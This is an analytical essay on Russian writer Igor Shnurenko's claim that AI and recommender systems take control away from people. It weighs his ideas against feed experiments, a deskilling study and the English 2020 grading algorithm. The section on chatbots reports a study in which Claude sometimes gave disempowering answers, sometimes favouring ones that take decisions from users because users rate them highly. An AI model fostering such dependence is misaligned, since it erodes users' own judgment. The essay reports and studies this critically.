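# Igor Shnurenko's argument that AI takes control away from people

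## Who Igor Shnurenko is and what he means by artificial intelligence

Igor Anatolyevich Shnurenko is a Russian writer and lecturer who argues that artificial intelligence takes control away from people. He says algorithms, online platforms and automated decision systems weaken human judgment and make people dependent, and control then passes to the machines and their owners. His best documented statements date from 2020 to 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and chatbots became common. Researchers writing mainly in English have made similar-sounding arguments that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, and that human influence over the economy, culture and the state could shrink gradually as AI replaces human participation. Shnurenko came to the subject from media work and philosophy, and he does not believe that a machine can ever have a mind equal to a human's.

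### Career and books

In 2020, Shnurenko published *«Темная онтология» в историческом контексте «отрицания сознания»* ("Dark Ontology" in the Historical Context of the "Denial of Consciousness"), an article in the Russian philosophy journal *Filosofskie nauki* about thinkers who treat conscious experience as an illusion. In his author note, he described himself as a lecturer at TechnoScience, a public library in north-western Moscow, and an expert of the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank that the Russian state set up in 2010. These affiliations may no longer hold. He also created a YouTube channel called "AntiTuring", presumably a reference to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's.

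According to the author page *Igor Shnurenko* from Iztok-Zapad, the Sofia publisher of his books in Bulgarian, Shnurenko founded high-tech media, wrote screenplays, works as an independent cybersecurity expert, and has published in English under the pseudonym Cyril Gilson. The page also lists him as a participant in conferences and seminars at institutions such as the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Higher School of Economics. These details are plausible, but the page exists to sell books, so its praise of him as a "globally influential lecturer" is not evidence of his influence.

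Shnurenko wrote the first book, "The Demon Within", before COVID, added a preface in September 2020, and published it in Russian in 2021. The Bulgarian translation, *Демонът отвътре* (2022), includes that preface, which sets out the plan of a series. He had already written a sequel, "The Hacked Human", during the 2020 lockdown. It is about people whose attention and choices outsiders can steer, and about a "digital Leviathan", a global system with some features of a state. When he wrote the preface, he was working on a third book, on the history of AI as an idea and a practice.

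The sequel, *The Hacked Man. Homo fractus*, came out in Bulgarian in March 2023, followed by *To Kill Leviathan* in February 2024. It is unclear whether *To Kill Leviathan* is the history he had promised, because the publisher files it under globalisation, modern history and geopolitics. Its original Russian date is also uncertain, so the Bulgarian date does not establish that he wrote it after ChatGPT appeared. Iztok-Zapad lists three more titles without dates. *The God Killer* continues his work on transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology. *The Tower Manager* is a dystopian novel, and *The Epstein Archipelago* is labelled only "new".

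The public record of Shnurenko's views is therefore narrow, consisting mainly of one long interview, the 2020 article, the preface and detailed contents of "The Demon Within", and publishers' pages. No independent reviews or scholarly discussions of his work are known, though Russian-language reviews may exist. The claim that his 2020 article started a "broad debate" comes only from the publisher.

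Shnurenko's Bulgarian publisher issued "The Demon Within" as number 21 in a series called "Katechon", a New Testament word for the force that holds back the Antichrist. The series includes standard works by the historian William McNeill and the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein. It also includes work by the Russian nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin and Edward Griffin's *The Creature from Jekyll Island*, a conspiratorial account of how bankers founded the US Federal Reserve. The publisher's list proves nothing about Shnurenko's argument, but his preface contains a somewhat similar mixture. Much of it is social criticism that a reader can check, but in one passage he writes of a "so-called" pandemic and suggests that someone is already regulating the number of people on Earth, "softly" for now (in translation from the Bulgarian). He offers no evidence for this, and his account of the AI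 industry doesn't depend on it.

### An industry where others see a mind

Shnurenko titled the preface "Does artificial intelligence exist?", and he begins his answer with how films have led people to picture AI. Some think of the red eye of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and others of Ava, the beautiful android in *Ex Machina*. Both are cleverer than the people around them and can pretend to be harmless before they attack. Shnurenko writes that programmers smile at such images because to them AI is only a complicated algorithm.

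He then describes how different people encounter the same system. For a Chinese engineer who comes to a hangar to change the water cooling, artificial intelligence is hardware, endless rows of servers. For Anastasia, a housewife in Texas, it is Alexa, Amazon's talking cylindrical loudspeaker in the corner of her room. Shnurenko jokes that the speaker tells her she has 12 years left to live, then apologises and corrects the figure to 21. For Thierry, a Congolese boy, AI is his job in the cramped cage of a tin mine. For Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and then the richest man in the world, it is the backbone of his business's food chain. Shnurenko says that Thierry, the Chinese engineers, Russian programmers and hundreds of thousands of others all work for that chain, including Anastasia.

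Later in the preface, he writes that "a whole pyramid of material resources, knowledge and human labour" stands behind the AI industry (again in translation). The book's second chapter, on what is inside the "black box", follows that pyramid roughly from the bottom up. It opens with Amazon and a section called "Big Brother's Ear", then turns to the geology of AI and the "tantalum wars". Tantalum is a metal used in small electronic components, and much of it comes from central Africa. The next sections are about the assembly of parts and about data, "invisible gold". A section titled "Mechanical Turks" takes its name from an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden inside. Amazon reused the name for an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small sums, including labelling the pictures and texts used to train AI systems. The chapter then covers "cloud exploitation"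 and the user as a resource, and reaches the black box that makes decisions only near the end.

This definition of AI is useful because anyone with access to contracts, payrolls and shipping records can find out who digs the tin, who labels the images and who keeps the profit, while philosophers have not settled whether a machine thinks. It also explains why Shnurenko could speak of AI's power over people in 2020, when the systems on sale were much weaker than those of 2026, since an industry can be powerful even when its products are still fairly limited.

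But the definition is very wide. Most tin goes into solder, which is used in washing machines and car radios as well as servers, so Thierry's mine would exist without AI. The example shows that AI depends on the ordinary electronics trade and involves the same abuses. To show that AI made those abuses worse, Shnurenko would need figures on how much of the demand for tin or tantalum comes from AI, and the preface has none.

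The housewife is a harder case. She has bought a device and receives a service from it, while the company gets her business and a record of what she says and wants. Calling this "work" highlights that she provides something valuable unpaid. It also groups her with a boy in a mine, although she can unplug the device whenever she likes. Much of Shnurenko's later argument depends on whether she is really free to do so, or whether habit and convenience already prevent her.

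He sometimes departs from the industrial picture, too. The preface presents the machine itself as the actor, opening with "smart things" that listen to people, decide for them, will one day surpass them and will kill them in the next war. A few pages later he argues nearly the opposite, that people who announce that the machine will rule the world and that humanity can only negotiate its surrender are trying to bring about what they predict. The second position fits the pyramid of mines, firms and workers better, because the pyramid has owners who could choose differently. Shnurenko says that the future is not fixed, and that AI systems could raise people to new levels of creative and cognitive ability if nobody used them for division, mass surveillance and killing. In 2020 he objected more to how AI was used and who owned it than to the software.

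Shnurenko also writes that Russia adopts contactless banking, face recognition and distance learning faster than most countries but hardly discusses their effects on society, and that it takes its images of the future from Hollywood. He calls the country a colony that will be valuable only as a supplier of "the new oil", human behaviour, which he jokes will be sold under the brand name "Urals", like Russian crude. The joke extends his industrial definition of AI to countries, some of which own the industry while others supply its raw material.

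### Neural networks and recommender systems

In the preface, Shnurenko writes that the "good old" AI of the twentieth century rested on mathematical logic, with programmers writing rules and the machine applying them. He says probabilistic and statistical models, by which he mostly means neural networks, have since replaced that approach almost entirely. This is a fair summary of the field in 2020.

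A neural network is a program made of many simple units, arranged in layers. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each one by a "weight", adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the unit computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the function. The output then becomes an input for units in the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the network's answers are useless. Engineers train it by showing it examples, say photographs with the right labels attached, measuring how far each answer is from the right one, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After millions of such steps the network may recognise a cat in a photograph that it has never processed before. No one wrote a rule for recognising cats. Whatever rule there is lies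 spread over the weights, often billions of them, and even the engineers who trained the network can read it only in part. That is the sense in which Shnurenko and many others speak of a black box.

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what each user sees, using data on past behaviour. A video service, for instance, records what a viewer clicked, how long they watched and where they stopped. A model, now usually a neural network, estimates how likely the viewer is to watch each available video, and the service puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of the screen. The service then adds the viewer's response to the data, so the next ranking depends partly on what the last one showed them. The operators choose a quantity to increase, such as minutes watched, and the software finds whatever ordering increases it, without needing to understand the viewer or have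 any intention towards them.

Shnurenko feared that success with such models would persuade "technocrats", his word for the business leaders, officials and engineers who want to run society by calculation, that they could do without science. He gives the example of predicting what will happen outside a window in the next second. People once needed theories for this, from gravitation to quantum mechanics. Now they can film the scene many times, feed the recordings to a supercomputer and get a statistical forecast that will be more accurate than the physicists'. He concludes, with heavy irony, that it is time to close the institutes of physics and keep a few people in each field to supply the machine with data.

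The example combines a sound point with a doubtful one. A model that has learned from footage can forecast well without explaining its forecasts, which are least reliable when something happens that the footage did not contain. Physicists, by contrast, can calculate the path of a spacecraft that nobody has yet launched. That gives institutes a good reason to keep their physicists, and Shnurenko names no institute that dismissed them on the grounds he describes. To support his prediction about what managers and ministers will believe about AI, he would need evidence about those managers and ministers.

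He also misstates a figure when arguing that science is far from understanding the mind. He says that researchers have studied the nematode, a roundworm with a brain of "only 800 neurons", for decades and still cannot predict what it will do in the next second. The species that laboratories usually study, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons in its common form. The correct number would strengthen his argument, since an even smaller nervous system has proved hard to predict, but the mistake is a reason to check his figures before relying on them.

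### Strong AI

Shnurenko distinguishes all these systems from strong AI, an artificial mind equal to the human mind, which he considers impossible in principle. "The Demon Within" has sections on the obstacles to building strong AI, on a "barrier of meaning" that AI runs into, and on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle argued that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. The usual reply is that any understanding belongs to the man, rulebook and room as a whole. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not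 know a word of Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about who was right.

Other Russian philosophers viewed AI quite differently at the time. A few months after Shnurenko's article, the same journal published Dubrovsky's (2021) *Задача создания Общего искусственного интеллекта и проблема сознания* (The Task of Creating General Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Consciousness). Dubrovsky treated general AI as a research programme of strategic importance for Russia and credited Sberbank, the country's largest bank, with a leading role in organising it. Shnurenko had mocked the bank in his preface, where an invented Dr Petrov raves about a Sberbank in which robots have replaced the whole staff.

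Dubrovsky and Shnurenko define the goal differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Dubrovsky means a system whose capabilities approach those of natural intelligence, while Shnurenko means a mind. A machine could in theory match people at every task and have no inner experience. Dubrovsky's programme would then have succeeded, but Shnurenko could still say that strong AI does not exist. There is also no agreed test for whether a machine has a mind. In 2024 Belov and Malofeykin, in *Модели объяснения сознания в контексте проблемы определения сильной формы ИИ* (Models for Explaining Consciousness in the Context of Defining Strong AI), were still looking for criteria, and they turned to Searle, Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, three philosophers who disagree about what consciousness is.

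Shnurenko's case against the AI industry does not depend on his being right in this dispute. A recommender system determines what appears first on the screen, even though no one thinks it has a mind.

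## How people lose their own judgment, in his account

Shnurenko has to explain how a system that ranks what people see could also make them lose their judgment, since choosing what appears first on a screen doesn't by itself determine what the viewer thinks of it. He describes the viewer as a "hacked human", someone whose attention, emotions and choices outsiders can steer, usually without the person noticing. The metaphor comes from computing, where an intruder can run a machine while its owner carries on as usual.

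Shnurenko's account has five premises. Two are in the 2020 preface to "The Demon Within", and the other three come from his long interview, which also predates ChatGPT.

### From distraction to assigned lives

Shnurenko's account starts with attention. In the preface, he asks how anyone could take away people's will to act, and he finds the answer in the lockdowns of 2020. The method he describes is to separate people, so that they lose the motive to talk to each other, and then keep them from caring about anything important. "Perhaps", he writes, this is why the attention economy exists, meaning the business of holding people's attention and selling it. He argues that while someone consumes "content", others are buying and selling that person, who stops thinking critically and stops thinking about family, society and a future that he or she could otherwise change. Shnurenko says he is still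 waiting for the perfect consumer to start growing wool, like the exiles on the Island of Fools in Nikolai Nosov's Soviet children's story about Neznayka on the Moon.

The "perhaps" is important because a company that sells advertising has a reason to hold people's attention whether or not anyone wants a passive population. Shnurenko could therefore be right that people become passive but wrong that anyone intends it.

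The next premise is that convenience leads people to hand over decisions and responsibility. It comes from a passage on *Black Mirror*, a British television series about the bad side of new technologies. Shnurenko writes that comfort "requires complete submission to the soulless system" (in translation from the Bulgarian) and that giving responsibility to a gadget produces monsters. Here he draws morals from fiction and gives no case of a real person who handed over a decision. Earlier in the preface, he says that people regard pressing keys as work, prefer just to touch them, and will soon find even that too much effort.

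Professor Sidorov, an invented character in the preface, comes closer to a claim about lost skills. He complains that nobody can remember telephone numbers any more, because people forget a number as soon as they enter it in their phone. The professors are satirical, and Sidorov also thinks that intelligence does not exist because Gagarin flew into space and did not see any. Their lines are not Shnurenko's views, but after they vanish he adds that what they said is worth thinking about.

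To explain why people put up with losing control to AI, Shnurenko starts from Karl Marx, who argued in 1844 that workers who sell their labour become estranged from what they make, from their own activity and from other people. Shnurenko argues that people who are already estranged from themselves fear making decisions, so they welcome a system that decides for them. This differs a good deal from Marx, whose workers submit because they need wages. It is closer to the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who argued in *Escape from Freedom* (1941) that isolated modern people run from freedom into submission. The difference matters because a change of ownership might help if people submit for wages, but it would not remove a fear of making decisions.

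Shnurenko then says that developers and officials are hacked too, and therefore build systems that steer people further. In the preface he suggests that the educated "creative class" may be easier to manage than ordinary workers because it is more open to "symbolic attacks". If the people in charge are also hacked, he doesn't have to assume that a clear-headed group at the top plans everything. But this fits badly with another passage in the preface, where technocrats use absurd orders and digital surveillance to "format" people's consciousness, apparently on purpose.

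The last premise is that algorithms assign people their paths in life. His example is a child whom an algorithm selects to become a stoker, a worker who feeds coal into a boiler. In the preface's more lurid version, the technocrats erase the personalities of children and teenagers and write on them as if on blank paper. A chapter of "The Demon Within" about neural networks and "the market of souls" also includes a section on how to identify weak students.

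### What the word "hacked" covers

Shnurenko uses one word for at least four different things. The broadest is influence, which is any change that something outside a person makes to what that person thinks, feels or does. It can happen without anyone steering it. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rain changed the emotional content of people's posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it was not raining.

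Manipulation requires someone with an aim who gets a result by bypassing another person's judgment, in a way that would work less well if that person knew about it. Dependence means being unable to manage without help any longer, or managing only with great difficulty. In willing delegation, a person knowingly hands over a decision and can take it back.

A driver who chooses a destination and lets a navigation app choose the route is delegating, and most drivers lose nothing they care about. If the company secretly routes drivers past a shop that pays for the traffic, it is manipulating them, even if the detour takes only a minute. If a driver can't cross her own town without the app, she has become dependent on it, although nobody has deceived her.

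The user of a ranked feed never hands over any particular decision, because the posts are already ranked when she opens the app. The ranking is bound to influence her. Whether the operator is also manipulating her depends on what it is trying to achieve and whether she would object if she found out. Many people would probably object to a feed that put enraging posts first because angry users stay longer.

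An algorithm that places pupils in schools or streams need not affect their minds. A girl whom the software sends to a vocational course may know exactly what happened, think it was wrong and be able to say why. Autonomy means being able to form judgments and to act on them, and she has lost only the ability to act on them, so it is misleading to call her hacked. A right of appeal would help her a great deal but do little for the user of the feed, who has no decision to appeal against.

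Evidence for one premise is often not evidence for the next. Proof that feeds change people's moods would not show that people depend on them, and proof of dependence would not show that anybody is assigning children to boiler rooms.

### How anyone could tell

Shnurenko says that most hacked people do not know they have been hacked. This makes the claim hard to test by asking people, because his theory fits both those who deny being steered and those who admit it.

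Researchers can get around this by changing the system and watching what happens. If they altered the feeds of a random half of users and the two halves went on feeling and acting alike, that would count against Shnurenko. So would finding that people still made the same choices, and stood by them, after they learned in detail how a system steered them and could easily switch it off. He could reply that the hacking goes too deep for such tests to detect. But then no observation could count against the claim, and it would no longer distinguish a hacked person from anyone else. In the preface he names no observation that would change his mind.

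### Experiments on feeds

Shnurenko relies on experiments that changed people's emotions through their feeds. The best known is Facebook's own, described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For a week in January 2012, the company altered the feeds of a large share of 689,003 users, showing some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer posts with negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

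Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these changes amounts to about one positive word fewer per thousand, a difference that researchers could detect only with an enormous sample.

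The experiment is better evidence of what a platform can do without telling anyone. Facebook treated acceptance of its general data policy as consent. In an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, wrote that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Kramer and colleagues wrote that emotions spread without people's awareness, but they measured emotion by counting words and did not ask users what they had noticed. They also did not measure critical thinking, so their study gives little support to Shnurenko's premise about attention.

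*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a later version of which appeared in *Science*, reports a newer and more informative experiment. In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. The participants agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds, so the researchers did not need the platform's cooperation. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days with no changes, the extension moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others' for a week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

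Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those with 91.2% less exposure to the hostile posts than the control group ended up 2.11 degrees warmer, while those with 23.1% more exposure ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the first is 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of change in American partisan hostility. Anger also moved by about five points out of 100 in the expected direction while people were using the feed, but the researchers found no significant emotional effects in the survey after the experiment.

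This is good evidence for part of the idea of the hacked human, because changing the ranking changed how people in both parties felt. But removing nine-tenths of the most hostile political material changed their feelings by about two degrees, which is far from controlling them. The researchers also found no significant change in the time people spent on X. They did not test whether people reasoned any worse, so the premise that feeds switch off critical thinking remains untested here.

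However, Piccardi and colleagues cite large studies on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election that found no evidence that a simple chronological feed or a change in exposure to like-minded sources affected polarisation. A feed's content may matter more than whether an algorithm orders it.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people notice. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said that the extension had not affected their experience on X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Few people worked out what was going on, which seems to favour Shnurenko. But the 74.2% includes the control groups, whose posts the researchers had not reordered and for whom "no impact" was more or less the right answer, so it does not show that three-quarters of the people whose feeds had changed missed it.

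### Asking a chatbot what to do

Chatbots are a better test than feeds of the premises about convenience and the fear of deciding, because people ask chatbots for advice, often repeatedly, while a feed influences people who have not asked it anything. Shnurenko seems not to have commented on dependence on chatbots, and he wrote *The Hacked Man* before ChatGPT existed.

The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values,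 the team mostly measured the potential for such harm, and looked separately for signs that it had happened.

Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over value judgments or personal decisions were rarer still. The team found signs of people actually adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acting against their values in 0.018%. Moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

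The worst cases Sharma and colleagues describe are close to what Shnurenko had in mind. Users asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent the chatbot's words unchanged and came back for the next instruction. Some could not decide whether to shower or eat first. Users generally sought this direction themselves. In a separate set of feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. So the premise about convenience holds for some people, as does the idea that people may welcome having someone else decide.

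The explanation from estrangement has much weaker support. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment among vulnerable users, such as people in a mental health crisis or cut off from others. That fits Shnurenko's picture of frightened people who would rather not choose. But a person in an acute crisis may just need immediate help, and the data don't show that she was estranged from herself beforehand or that her work had caused it.

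The study also distinguishes between users whom Shnurenko groups together. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept them, as he would expect. But many who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and knew they had let the machine act for them.

The low rates are evidence against any claim that most Claude users are in this condition, but they are not very reassuring. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because people who regret something later may never tell the chatbot. A single conversation also can't show a habit that grows over years. In the feedback data, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for unclear reasons. Claude was also both the classifier and the subject, although its ratings were within one severity level of human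 raters' more than 95% of the time.

### Losing a skill

Dependence can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They do not count her as disempowered, because she can still see the world accurately and live by her values. They say deference can be harmless too, since a patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting on exactly what she wants. Shnurenko's premise about convenience does not allow for these cases, because he treats comfort itself as submission.

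Losing a skill matters more when somebody needs it and the machine is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It includes only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

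The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the AI was the cause, the result supports the idea that convenient tools make people dependent, but the psychological causes Shnurenko describes aren't needed to explain it. The doctors still carried out the examinations and made the decisions, so they had not given up responsibility. Nobody had manipulated them, and there is no sign that they were afraid to decide.

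### The builders and the stoker

None of these studies tests whether developers are hacked, but Sharma and colleagues point to a simpler reason why developers might build systems that steer people. Companies train chatbots partly on what users prefer in the short term, and users sometimes prefer answers that take decisions away from them. Even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering one. Clear-headed engineers could therefore produce the result that Shnurenko fears just by giving people the answers they rate highly.

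Anthropic employees helped write and publish this criticism of their own product, which is some evidence against the idea that the builders cannot see what they are doing. Shnurenko partly answers this in his preface, where he writes that serious English-language books about technology mainly give the system feedback, so that those who benefit from it can find its weak points and prepare for them. Some companies surely do use criticism that way. But if he treats developers' silence as evidence that they are hacked, and their criticism as evidence that the system is maintaining itself, then nothing they do could count against his argument.

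The studies of feeds and chatbots do not cover the case of the child who is to become a stoker, because they do not deal with institutions that place people. A real case occurred in England in August 2020, a month before the date on Shnurenko's preface. The government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the regulator Ofqual set grades with a statistical formula that lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils who had lost university places protested in the streets, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

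An algorithm had briefly assigned thousands of young people to different futures, much as Shnurenko feared, but they noticed immediately and challenged it successfully, partly because each had a teacher's grade to compare with the formula's. A child sorted by software since primary school would have no other assessment to compare, and might grow up believing he had chosen to work in the boiler room himself.

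## Who ends up in control, and what he would do about it

The English pupils of 2020 knew whom to blame, because a regulator had chosen the formula and ministers could drop it. Shnurenko gives two different answers about who controls the system as a whole. In his long interview of March 2022, he names owners and planners: Google, Facebook, the fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard, and the technocrats. He also says that a "digital Leviathan", made up of platforms, data, algorithms and institutions, already directs events. If the owners and planners are in charge, a government could take power back from them, but they may not have that power if the Leviathan already directs events.

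### The owners

BlackRock and Vanguard invest other people's savings, much of it through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500. They are therefore among the largest shareholders of nearly every big American company, including Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's parent Meta. An index fund holds Meta because Meta is on the list, and would hold it whatever Meta did to its users. Still, someone who keeps finding the same two names in company after company could easily conclude that they run everything.

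The fund managers' votes at shareholders' meetings matter at many companies, but much less at the two that Shnurenko names. Mark Zuckerberg has special shares that carry more than half the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long had a similar arrangement at Alphabet.

The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu raised a more careful version of this worry in 2018. They argued that American air fares were higher on routes where the same funds owned large stakes in competing airlines. Others dispute the result. Even if it holds, it shows only that companies compete less hard, which they could do without a shared plan for society. To show a plan, Shnurenko would need documents or witnesses, or at least a case in which these firms gave up money for a common aim.

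The same problem affects his suggestion that someone is "regulating" the number of people on Earth. Shnurenko argues that the pandemic showed automated factories would keep running even if everyone were locked at home, so the new world does not need so many people. But carmakers across Europe and North America shut their plants in the spring of 2020, and hospitals, warehouses and food shops stayed open because people went to work in them. The world's population also kept growing, passing eight billion in November 2022 by the United Nations' estimate. Even if the factories had kept running, a possible motive for reducing the population would not be evidence that anyone had acted on it.

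### The digital Leviathan

The second answer takes its name from Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who in 1651 described the state as a Leviathan, an artificial person that people create by agreeing to obey one ruler. Like Shnurenko, the Russian writer Mamychev (2022) updated this image. *Digital Leviathan*, Mamychev's article in a Russian political science journal, set out scenarios for how the Leviathan might develop in the twenty-first century.

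The people Shnurenko describes often do not know that they have a ruler, whereas Hobbes's subjects knew who theirs was. In the preface, he says that a "swarm consciousness" (in translation from the Bulgarian) has replaced the personality that the hacked human lost. In the interview, he says that the Leviathan works through a "synthetic unconscious". The psychologist Carl Jung had argued that all people share an inherited layer of the mind, which produces similar figures and stories in the myths and dreams of distant cultures. Shnurenko believes that machines now run an artificial replacement for this layer, so that people take their fears and wishes from the system and mistake them for their own.

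Psychologists have never found good evidence for Jung's inherited layer of the unconscious, but the claim about machines doesn't depend on it. People pick up much of what they fear and want from the stories around them, and software now affects which stories reach them. A bigger problem is that Jung's unconscious was common to everybody, whereas a recommender system gives each user a different selection, so two neighbours may share fewer images than their parents did when there were three television channels.

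Chatbots may fit the idea better, because millions of people now get their words from a handful of models. In an experiment Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, nearly 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas better on average, but those stories also resembled each other more. This is a small sign of a shared, machine-made stock of images, though all the writers knew where their ideas had come from.

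The claim that the Leviathan "already directs events" is much larger, and events in the month of the interview count against it. On 4 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia blocked Facebook, and later that month a Moscow court banned the company's social networks as extremist. One of the owners on Shnurenko's list thus lost most of its access to his own country by government order. He could answer that the Russian state is also part of the Leviathan, since his definition includes institutions. But if the Leviathan includes both Facebook and the government that blocked it, its parts are in conflict, and it is hard to see in what sense it directs events.

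### Whether the two answers fit together

In the 2020 article, Shnurenko writes that if a technocratic elite gains power over history, everyone becomes unfree, including the elite. He says its plan for controlling history will determine everything its members do, and they will treat anyone who resists, even one of their own, as an enemy or an apostate. This offers one way to connect the owners with the Leviathan.

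On this reading, the owners build the system and then have to serve it. There is some truth in this, since the head of a video service who decides that people should watch less may lose advertisers to a competitor and then lose the job. Szymon Wróbel describes a similar arrangement on a London School of Economics blog. His "New Digital Leviathan" no longer depends on anyone's will, yet it creates new class relations, and the coders who write its rules may be the greatest source of hierarchy. Owners can profit from such a system, and coders can write its rules, without being able to decide where it goes.

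The two answers are still not fully consistent. The elite in the 2020 article is trapped by a plan it adopted, so at some point somebody was free to adopt it. Competition can trap people without any plan, since each firm only has to fear the others. Zuckerberg is also a poor example of a trapped owner. His shareholders can't outvote him, so he could make Facebook less absorbing and keep his job, though at great cost.

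Shnurenko needs to decide between these accounts because they call for different measures. Breaking up a company would help if its owners were pursuing a plan. But if competition drives the system, a breakup might make things worse because more firms would compete for the same hours of attention, and only a rule binding all of them would help.

### The argument about consciousness

The remark about the unfree elite comes from a mostly philosophical article in which Shnurenko argues that certain theories of the mind have made rule by algorithm look acceptable. He starts from the British philosopher Galen Strawson, who calls theories that treat conscious experience as an illusion "the Denial" and counts Paul Feyerabend, Richard Rorty and Daniel Dennett among the deniers. Shnurenko adds Levi Bryant, an American philosopher who posted his "Axioms for a Dark Ontology" online in 2013. Bryant holds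 that existence has no plan, that nothing exists without a physical basis, and that human beings are one kind of animal among others. In an earlier book, *The Democracy of Objects*, he gave people, atoms, stones and countries equal status.

Shnurenko then turns to politics. If experience is an illusion, a person is only behaviour and information processing, which machines have too. Technocrats equate free will with the freedom to choose among options. A machine-learning program already chooses among algorithms, so they conclude that a robot has about as much free will as a person. They even prefer the robot, because it pursues a fixed goal and they can predict it, while people have moods that affect their whole view of the world. To anyone who thinks this way, ruling people by algorithm seems harmless, because people have nothing it could take away.

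Shnurenko is right that choosing among options is not the same as being free. A viewer can pick any of fifty recommended videos, but software chose which fifty to show. A free person can also ask for something that isn't on the list, or wonder who made the list.

The first step is much weaker. Shnurenko objects that if all experience is an illusion, the experience of having an illusion must be one too, and he compares the deniers to Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars. Keith Frankish, a British philosopher who calls his position illusionism, accepts that people feel pain and see red, but denies that these states have the private, indescribable quality that many philosophers find in them. On his view, the brain misrepresents its own activity as having that quality, much as a faulty gauge can wrongly show a full tank without experiencing anything. Strawson replies that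 pain is different, because if it seems to hurt, it hurts. Philosophers have not settled this, but Shnurenko's summary of illusionism is inaccurate.

Dennett, the best-known "denier", fits the political part of the argument even less well. Shnurenko quotes Dennett telling readers that they have no authority over what happens inside them, only over what seems to happen. But Dennett also spent decades defending free will, by which he meant roughly the ability to act on reasons, foresee consequences and avoid being manipulated. In 2023, the year before he died, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* on "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. He thought they could destroy human freedom, and he wanted heavy penalties for making them, like those for forging money. His position on AI was therefore quite close to Shnurenko's.

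Bryant's axioms do not suit the technocrats much better. Shnurenko calls them a manifesto for the people who benefit from the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase popularised by Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. According to Shnurenko, these people want to calculate the future, but Bryant's axioms hold that the world runs on chance. In one axiom, which Shnurenko quotes as an example of moralising, Bryant blames history's worst abuses on people who believed they were serving a historical goal. That criticism would also apply to an elite with a plan for history. Shnurenko also says that machine-learning researchers took notice of the axioms, but he cites none of them. He places Bryant at the University of Texas at Austin, but Bryant teaches at Collin College, a community college near Dallas.

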